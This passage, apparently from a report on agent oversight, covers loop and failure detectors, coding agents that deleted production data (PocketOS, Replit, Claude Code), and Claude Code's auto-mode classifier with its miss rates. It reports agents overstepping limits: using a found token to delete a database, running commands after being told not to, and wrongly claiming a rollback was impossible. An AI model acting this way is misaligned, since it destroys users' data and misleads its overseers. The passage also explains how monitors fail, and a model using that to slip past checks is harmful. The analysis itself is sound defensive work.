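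Khan and Khan report that the observer cut repetition by 52–62% on loop-prone tasks, at about 11% overhead. The 52% figure comes from an earlier trial of two sessions on a single task, the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In that trial, the share of distinct words that one step had in common with the next fell from 0.37 to 0.18. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* treats reasoning as stagnant only when this kind of overlap exceeds 0.75, so by that standard the agent wasn't looping even without the observer. Across the six tasks of the main experiment, the observer's average effect on repetition was about zero.

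The probe's main result is an AUROC of 0.840. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen degraded step a higher risk score than a randomly chosen on-track step, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Khan and Khan had only 10 degraded steps and 25 on-track ones, so a score of 0.840 means the probe ranked about 210 of the 250 possible pairs correctly. With so few examples, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.68 to 1 for the true value. They also tried four layers of the network and reported the best, which tends to inflate the result. A second round of data collection produced only three degraded steps, too few to compute the score.

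The labels are also a problem because they came from the observer. A probe that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce the observer's mistakes too. It could still be useful for predicting the observer's labels without running the observer, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the probe or the observer detects real loops.

Khan and Khan describe the companions' effect on structured tasks as neutral or negative and advise leaving them off, but the results for individual tasks are more mixed. They measure effects on quality with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The observer lowered quality on the database task (−0.82) and raised it on the algorithm-design task (+0.77). Both the observer and the probe lowered quality by 0.82 on one of the two loop-prone puzzles. The observer's effects on the two structured tasks average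 about −0.03, but the summary gives −0.29.

With three runs per condition and the agent's own model doing the grading, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In several runs the companion never intervened and quality still matched or exceeded the baseline, which also suggests chance. Khan and Khan rightly call their work a feasibility study. It shows that a probe adds little enough overhead to run at every step, but does not establish whether a probe works.

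### Predicting failure early

Larger studies from 2026 predict whether a run will fail for any reason, and the main benefit is saved computing. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) also uses probes on internal activations, which predicted failure across six combinations of settings before the agent's visible behaviour was as informative. This method requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have. *StopLoss* (2026) doesn't need that access because it predicts failure from short stretches of actions and results.

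In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor stops a run once it is at least 90% confident that the run will succeed or that it will fail. On one benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On another, it stopped 37%, was correct for 90% of those, and saved 16% of steps. It therefore stopped roughly 7% of all runs on the first benchmark and 4% on the second because of wrong predictions. Such errors are more tolerable when researchers are running thousands of practice tasks than when someone needs the result of each run for their work.

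*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises a doubt about results of this kind because a predictor may recognise hard tasks instead of failing runs. Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed on an easy task and 10 of 100 succeed on a hard one. A monitor that identifies the task but ignores what the agent does gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 200 runs. Among runs of the same task it scores 0.5, which is chance. It would also be useless to an operator deciding whether to restart a particular run, since the new run would face the same task.

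The proper test of a detector compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. FailFast–RestartSmart already trains on such pairs. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, it cut token use by 14.6–20.4% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 70 of 100 runs would succeed, the system would wrongly stop three or four of them. Because it restarts the runs it stops, a false alarm requires a second attempt but doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

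A false-alarm rate also needs to hold for the whole run. A monitor that checks after every step gets many chances to be wrong. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of healthy runs with 50 steps will trigger at least one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method, E-valuator, that controls the total. After each step, a separate model scores how well the run seems to be going. The monitor then computes

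*M*ₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run)

and raises an alarm when *M*ₜ reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. In successful runs *M*ₜ averages 1 at every step. A result in probability theory, Ville's inequality, then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the run lasts and however often anyone looks.

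For a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20. Suppose each new score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. *M*ₜ then goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the alarm sounds at the fifth step. One score that is half as likely in a failing run as in a successful one would halve *M*ₜ and delay the alarm by two steps. The number of repeats needed to trigger the alarm therefore depends on the strength of the evidence, rather than on an arbitrary threshold as in loop detectors.

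The guarantee assumes that the operator knows how scores are distributed in both failing and good runs. In practice, the operator has to estimate these distributions from past runs, and the estimates can become invalid when the agent moves to a new kind of work. A variant sets the alarm level from a calibration sample. It usually catches more failures, but its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability over the choice of sample. Neither version bounds the miss rate. If the scoring model can't distinguish failing runs from good ones, *M*ₜ will stay near 1 and the monitor will almost never raise an alarm, so it will meet its 5% limit on false alarms while missing most failures.

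### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to warn the agent. A false warning does little harm, so a warning suits an early and uncertain alarm. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) matches the wording of the warning to the strength of the evidence. After two identical calls, the harness tells the agent that it has repeated itself and should read the latest result. When the detector has found only a rough similarity between stretches of work, the harness says that the actions may differ and suggests considering a different next step. However, a warning relies on the model that got stuck to correct itself. In Khan and Khan's trials with two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, the models received guidance but the quality of their work didn't improve.

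Refusing the repeated call is a firmer response. *CANDID* blocks the repeated action and near copies of it, such as a click close to the same spot, so the agent has to choose something else. OpenRouter warns developers that an agent can keep retrying a blocked call indefinitely unless they also set a limit that ends the run. With its recommended settings, the toolkit logs a repeat when the streak reaches two, blocks the call at three and ends the run at six.

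A different model may solve a problem that the first one is stuck on. OpenRouter can give the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back, with a limit on how often this happens in a conversation. The router in *Stop Going in Circles* lets a language model choose at most two actions before control returns to the faster model that normally makes the decisions. Both limits control cost by leaving most of the work to the cheaper model.

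Restarting from a checkpoint removes the failed attempts from the agent's history, where they might lead it to repeat them. Dubey rolled each flagged run back to the last step that had gathered facts and ran it again from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised overall success from 52% to 73% with about one extra model call per run. Rollbacks did harm in the experiment described earlier in which agents abandoned correct answers, so the benefit depends on how many of the flagged runs are failing.

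The restart point matters too, because a rollback that stops short of the original mistake leaves it in place. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) presents a method that finds an unbroken stretch of steps containing the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator can then restart the agent from just before that stretch.

A rollback restores the agent's history, and perhaps its files, but it doesn't undo changes to outside systems. In the upload run, the server may have received the report despite the timeout, so a second attempt could leave two copies there. The harness would have to check what the server had received before restarting.

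Stopping the run guarantees that it adds no further cost, but it also abandons the task, at least for the moment. OpenHands treats "stuck" as a final state alongside "finished" and "error". OpenRouter closes any unfinished tool calls when it stops a run, so that someone can resume the saved conversation. It also keeps its repeat counts during the pause, so an agent that goes straight back to its old call soon triggers the detector again.

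A person can often tell in seconds what the detector can't, such as whether a build is still running. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* pauses at the third identical call and asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" lets the call through once and rearms the detector, while "Break" adds a message that steers the agent elsewhere. This works well when a programmer is at the terminal, but an agent that runs overnight needs a default for when nobody answers. For a suspected loop, the sensible default is to stop, because a run that can be resumed loses only time.

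## Production data deleted by coding agents

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and fleets. The agent did this with a single request, so a detector that waits for a third identical call would not have helped. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Railway, the company hosting the database, responded with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on nearly everything the agent did but disagree about what made the deletion possible.

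### The deletion at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane describes as the most capable model on sale at the time. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, nobody had asked it to delete anything. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a service's data.

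To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then used curl, a common command for sending web requests, to send Railway the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

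The agent sent the command, which Crane and Railway both print, to Railway's general programming interface, which companies' deployment scripts use. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* instead describes the token as giving access through Railway's "API for AI agents". Railway does run a connector built for AI tools, which Crane criticises at length, but the agent didn't use it.

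Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and says PocketOS didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway confirms that it could, because the token had account-wide scope, the broadest available. Crane also claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway replies that narrower tokens were available, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that its process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

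Railway is probably right that narrower tokens existed, but that addresses only half of Crane's complaint. Railway's tokens can be limited by where they work but not by which operations they allow, although its OAuth logins for outside apps do let users grant specific permissions. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them needed access to production, and even the narrowest one might have been able to delete a production volume. The agent's request would have failed with a token limited to staging or to domain settings.

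### What the agent believed

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation. The headline calls this a confession. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of such details because part of the story comes from the chatbot.

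Railway independently confirms the token, the command and the loss of a production volume, but the only evidence for the agent's belief about staging is its own explanation. A model composes such an explanation afterwards from the history in its prompt and the user's question, so it can produce a plausible motive that played no part in the decision. The reasoning logged before the command would be better evidence, though still imperfect.

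If the explanation is accurate, a gate that read only the command would have lacked the same information as the agent. The word `volumeDelete` in the command is reason enough to pause, but the volume's ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. To find out, the gate would have had to look up the volume on Railway before allowing the command.

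### The written rules

The agent had two sets of written instructions, Cursor's own and the project rules that PocketOS had added. In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Git is a tool for recording versions of code. Crane says both safeguards failed at once.

The second rule banned overwriting code history, which didn't literally cover the agent's request to a hosting company. A sensible employee would have understood that the ban extended to deleting the database. A language model can usually draw the same inference, which is the advantage of written rules over fixed filters. A filter that blocked only destructive git commands would have allowed the request.

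Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real barrier has to be in the token system and the hosting company's interface. That seems right for a loss of this size. Written rules do help. In the experiment described earlier, where users falsely accused agents of errors, an instruction to demand evidence worked almost as well as a gate. But an instruction only makes mistakes less frequent and doesn't limit the damage when the agent makes one.

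Enforced limits can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its restrictions. Operators therefore have to test enforced limits, for instance by telling the agent to delete a worthless file and checking that the harness blocks the deletion.

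### Backups within reach of the same command

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

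If *p* is the chance that something deletes the data, and *q* is the chance that the same event also destroys the backup, the chance of losing both is *p* × *q*. If a separate backup fails one time in a hundred, one deletion in a hundred is permanent. If the backup is stored inside the volume, *q* is 1 for any command that deletes the volume, so the backup offers no protection against that command. Such a copy could still be used to restore records after a faulty update corrupted them but left the volume in place, so Crane's argument that it protects against nothing that matters is too strong.

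Railway recovered the data, according to a 27 April post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, even those who haven't set up backups. The agent's request had also triggered a deletion of the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

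Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway restored. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer, docrocket-mad, assumed it was the disaster backup and asked for the same recovery after accidentally wiping a production database. The customer couldn't reach such a copy directly and had to request an escalation to Railway's engineers. So PocketOS couldn't undo the deletion with the means it had, and the data was recoverable only because Railway held a copy and chose to help. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

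### Who was at fault

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and Railway accepts part of the blame. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would probably have saved everything.

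Crane also asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Having to type the name would stop a tired engineer, but an agent can look up the name and send it in a second request. A text message works better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

Other customers put some of the blame on PocketOS. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person suggests that users will be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Both points are fair. Several people in the thread also wanted tokens with narrower permissions.

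Railway's statement is less convincing about its connector for AI tools. Railway says the connector offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but this holds only for requests that pass through the connector. An agent with a command line can bypass it by using a token it finds on the disk, which is how the PocketOS agent reached the database.

### Three other reported losses

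In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a founder's production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by danilchenko, counts this among four such deletions in ten months. The founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent in writing to change nothing, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. The agent later said it had panicked at seeing empty query results, though that is only its own account. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically. A reader's response to danilchenko's article proposes holding every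 destructive call in a queue until it is confirmed. Withdrawing the agent's write permission during the freeze would have been simpler.

In September 2026, a cleanup script written by Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's live project. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the incident from the developer's Reddit post, since deleted. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) explains that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look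 like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror. It also damaged the project's git history, which was stored in the same folder, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and many Reddit users blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

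The third case may not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of the AI claim, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported both the accusation and TV4's reply that an investigation had found "the human factor" responsible. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied any AI involvement and pointed to a failed backup. TV4 has confirmed that the edit is gone, that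 the raw footage survives and that the premiere has moved from November to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources. Without a confirmed agent, we can't examine what it believed, what it was authorised to do or what it was told, and a failed backup isn't evidence that one action destroyed both copies.

### Instructions that an agent breaks without knowing it

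The PocketOS and Claude Code agents apparently both mistook live data for something disposable. The PocketOS agent assumed the volume belonged to staging, and the Claude Code agent's script treated links as ordinary folders. An instruction to protect the originals can't prevent this mistake, however firmly worded, because the agent treats the deletion as allowed. Lemkin's instruction banned all changes, which left little room for misunderstanding, so it failed for a different reason.

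Checking the facts helps guard against a mistaken belief. Before running the cleanup script, the harness could have run it in a trial mode that only listed the real location of each file it would delete. The list would have been more than seven times as long as the mirror's contents, and 87% of the entries would have pointed into the live project. A gate that checked only the command to run a script called "cleanup" would have had little basis for blocking it. Claude Code's automatic check before each action has to handle this kind of problem.

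Limiting an agent's permissions is more reliable than checking its actions because the limits work even when the agent and the check are both wrong. The Claude Code agent evidently had permission to delete anything in the project. If it had run under an account that could write only to the mirror, Windows would have blocked the deletions in the live folders. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files a command can reach, doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux. Without WSL2, a developer has to set up a separate account or a virtual machine by hand, and many won't do it.

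An operator can examine a backup the same way, by asking which credentials and commands could destroy it. A git history inside the project folder protects against a bad edit but not against a command that empties the folder. Pushing the history to a remote server helps only if the agent can't delete it there too, so the login stored on the developer's machine shouldn't have permission to do that.

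Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse. The accounting agent's retries fit this pattern, but the Claude Code agent reported its mistake unprompted once the script had finished. An honest report lets the operator stop other work on the disk and start recovery early. But this one came after all the deletions were done, so reporting can't replace a check before deletion begins.

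### Why these cases give no failure rate

Collected incidents can't show how often agents delete production data, because nobody counts the runs that end well. Four wipes in ten months could be an alarming record or a very good one, depending on whether agents worked on production systems a thousand times in that period or a hundred million. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor and calls the pattern "clear", but the list establishes only that such failures happen. The September developer's one disaster in eleven tasks doesn't give a rate either, since the press reported the story only because the eleventh task went wrong.

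The count of failures is also unreliable. Companies have good reasons not to disclose a deleted database, especially if they recover it, and stories like the Swedish one can be counted even though no agent was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page sensibly records that the agent "reportedly" deleted PocketOS's data. Operators can still draw a short list of weaknesses to look for from these cases, such as a forgotten token in a file, even though the failure rate is unknown.

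| Incident | What is confirmed | Missing barrier | Earliest point for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder and host agree on the token, the command and the recovery | A token without power to delete volumes | When PocketOS stored the token where the agent could read it |
| Replit, July 2025 | The founder reported the deletion, and Replit's chief executive acknowledged it | A freeze enforced through permissions | At the start of the freeze |
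| Claude Code, September 2026 | Only the developer's account, with no independent confirmation | Write access limited to the mirror | Before the script ran, by listing the real file locations |
| Swedish television edit, October 2026 | The loss and the delay; TV4 denies that AI was involved | A working backup | At a routine test of the backup, before the loss |

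## Claude Code's automatic check before each action

Claude Code used to ask its user before running almost any command, and users approved nearly all of these requests. They could turn the prompts off, but then mistaken commands ran unchecked. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions in the user's place. The classifier is a gate, because the harness waits for its verdict before running the action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise.

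Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the failures that the company had in mind when it built the classifier. Inside Anthropic, Claude had deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster and tried to change a production database. Anthropic attributes these failures to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The classifier also targets honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The PocketOS agent was apparently both overeager and mistaken when it used a token it had found and assumed that the volume belonged to staging.

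### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and most actions never reach the classifier. The lowest tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and any actions the user has approved in advance. Claude Code suspends any approval broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

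Edits to files inside the project, the middle tier, go through unchecked because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, although this only applies to work the user has committed. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier begins with a fast filter. A model receives the history and the proposed action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and outputs a single yes or no. An action that passes the filter runs immediately. If the filter flags the action, the same model receives the same input, except that the final instruction now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. This limits the slow, expensive reasoning to flagged actions.

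The model is prompted to compare the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. The block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. One exception lets the agent install packages the project already declares. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to judge the script's contents as well as the command that starts it.

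### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because they can contain persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. An agent that is about to overreach has usually already arrived at a reason like this, and a classifier that read it might make the same mistake. Tool results are the main way hostile text could reach the classifier, so Claude Code removes them to protect it from planted instructions.

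Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the agent's framing has more influence on the verdict in a longer record. Leaving out the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

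This design often leaves the classifier unable to check facts. If the agent cancels a job by its ID, the classifier can't tell whether the ID came from a query or the agent made it up. In the September cleanup case, the classifier could have read the script but couldn't have discovered that some of the folders were links to the live project. Anthropic has since partly fixed this problem for git. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and passes the output to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

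### A request to "clean up old branches"

In git, a branch is a separate line of work. Developers can keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with colleagues through a server. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete every match.

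Listing the branches changes nothing, so under the current rules it needs no review. The deletion is a shell command that no advance approval covers, so it goes to the classifier. The fast filter should flag the deletion because it destroys shared work. In the reasoning stage, the model must weigh the deletion against the request. The user never mentioned remote branches and may have meant only the local ones, and asking for a cleanup doesn't authorise a batch deletion. The classifier is therefore meant to block it.

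The agent receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. It might list the branches it wanted to delete and ask the user about them. A reply of "you can delete branches" shouldn't be enough, because Anthropic requires an approval to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, which here is the particular remote branches. An approval that names them normally covers only that deletion.

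A user can also add restrictions in conversation. For example, the classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But it finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation at every check, so they can be lost when the harness condenses a long history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

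| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage only receives actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release them but can't catch anything the filter missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. On the real calls, false alarms fell from about 850 to 40. On the overreaching actions, misses rose from between three and four to nine. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so it may be an average over several runs.)

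Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare overreach is and how much damage it does. If one call in 1,000 is an overreach, then over 10,000 calls the reasoning stage would remove about 810 false alarms but let through one more of the ten dangerous actions. If that action deletes a branch that a colleague can restore in five minutes, almost anyone would accept the trade. But if it deletes the $50,000 database from the earlier example, 810 interruptions at $2 each would have been much cheaper.

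The 17% is also uncertain because 52 is a small sample. A standard 95% interval contains every true miss rate *p* that is compatible with nine misses in 52, meaning that

|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

This holds for *p* between roughly 9% and 30%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one overreach in eleven to nearly one in three. The interval accounts only for random variation. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, so the filter would probably do worse than 6.6% on new cases.

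In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a loosely related request as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes), the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

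### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, examined this weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents worked through 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with requests that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond that scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 permitted actions (37%), a difference that could be due to chance.

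Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so the classifier had little information for judging them. In one task, the user asked to remove stale files from a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed removing only the user's own files. An employee given that request might well have made the same mistake. The 54% therefore measures how well the classifier guesses unstated wishes, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

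Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the scope, such as only files in the development area that belong to a named user and project, and resubmitted the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test. Verdicts varied a good deal across three runs on the same 24 actions, with 13, 10 and 16 misses. When the agents restarted the tasks with the scope stated, none attempted a forbidden action.

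Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier reduced misses from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer any request in the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Stating the scope seems to work better, although the researchers took their scope statements from the answer key, and nobody has tested the incomplete statements that a busy user would write.

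### How well people check the same commands

Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attempt to find out how carefully people review actions.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

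Human review added almost nothing to the classifier in this test. People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, while auto mode blocked 800 that people approved. People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length.

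With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain the gap, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers weren't risking their own code, and people who know they are in a study may reasonably assume the organisers have made it safe. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier whose main weakness is ambiguous consent. Anthropic ran the comparison when it was about to make auto mode the default. The result is good evidence that people stop reading prompts during routine work, but little evidence of how an engineer would act when protecting a system they run.

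Other evidence suggests that users approve prompts out of habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. That rate alone doesn't prove habit, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, provides stronger evidence, since practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

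Even a careful user can make a bad decision if the approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

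People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while the automated reviewer blocked about 54%. That difference is too small to mean much in a study of this size.

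The standing rules stopped only about 40%. Participants mostly chose "ask" as their rule, then approved the overreach when asked. Still, the 60% result means 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants answered 18 plain-language prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has much less reason to expect a bad one.

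Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

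This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

### The limit on repeated denials

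Auto mode pauses after three denied actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

The limit on denials matters because every further attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. It works only if false alarms are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with no real problems would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 checked calls on average. With the fast filter alone, the rate is 8.5%, so it would take about 235 calls, and the prompts that auto mode was supposed to remove would soon return.

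False alarms come in clusters, which makes it more likely that an agent will trigger the limit by accident. If they were independent, the chance would be about one in 16 million for any three consecutive calls. But an agent that needs a company server the classifier doesn't recognise will be blocked each time it tries to use it, and Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Three denials in a row are therefore a good reason to call a person, but weak evidence that the agent is doing something dangerous.

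In an unattended run, there may be nobody to call. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but the agent can also keep spending money, so the run needs a separate limit on turns or cost.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

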